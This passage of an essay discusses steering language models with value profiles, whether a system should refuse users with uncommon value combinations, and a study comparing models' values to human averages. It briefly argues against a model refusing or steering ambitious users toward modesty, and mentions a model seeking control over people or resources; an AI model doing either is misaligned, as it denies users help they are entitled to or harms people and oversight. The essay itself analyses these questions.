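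A profile of 19 numbers can describe someone who prizes both power and universalism, but steering may still fail them. On the flat circle of nine wedges used earlier, the vectors for power and universalism nearly cancel, so their sum is only 0.35 times as long as either. It points exactly at the wedge for conformity and tradition, halfway between power and universalism. The minister would get a weak push towards custom and obedience, which she didn't request. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that adding vectors assumes they act independently, and that opposing values may partly cancel. Describing both priorities in a prompt avoids this cancellation, though the model must still choose what to recommend when they conflict.

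### From a common pattern to a rule

There are some reasons for a system to be wary of holding or serving a combination of values that few people have. People will find a system easier to predict if its values go together in familiar ways. The usual pattern of human values may also contain practical knowledge. If most people who pursue power end up neglecting strangers, someone who hopes to pursue power without doing so would benefit from a warning. When a system knows little about a user, the common pattern is also the best first guess about that user's values.

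These are reasons to use the pattern for prediction and advice, not to impose it. A correlation describes how often values occur together, which alone doesn't establish what is permissible. Poole and Jahanbakhsh treat Schwartz's values as descriptive, neither good nor bad in themselves. Concluding that a system shouldn't serve the minister requires a further premise, such as that her combination of values leads her to harm people. That premise would justify the refusal equally well if her combination of values were common.

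How well a profile fits the circle is also a poor guide to whether it is dangerous. Someone who craves power and cares nothing for strangers fits perfectly, but the minister doesn't fit at all. A system that served only typical profiles would wrongly help the person who craves power instead of the minister.

Similar problems arise when researchers treat the average person as the standard for a model. *Do LLMs Have Values?* reports that commercial models are on average 0.98 units from the human mean, compared with an average distance of 0.53 between people, and treats this as evidence that the models' values are not human. That description may be right if the scores are sound. But the group with 10.5% of respondents is 0.69 units from the mean, and no one would call those people misaligned for that reason. Distance from the average is a defect in a model meant to simulate a population, but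 not necessarily in an assistant, which most people would probably want to be more honest and less interested in power than they are.

What a system values and whom it serves are separate decisions. A developer may have good reason to keep a model's own interest in power low, since a model that sought control over people or resources could do great harm. That is no reason for the model to give worse advice to an ambitious user who asks how to win a promotion. A model that steers every such user towards modesty imposes its own priorities on a choice that is mostly the user's. If the user wants to win the promotion by spreading lies about a colleague, the model should refuse to help because of the harm to the colleague, whatever the user's other values are.

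A system that tailors advice to people with unusual value profiles has to know their priorities, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that this knowledge could also make manipulation more effective. They call for informed consent that people can withdraw, and for telling users when a system has tailored an answer to their values. Both safeguards apply whether or not a person's values fit the circle.
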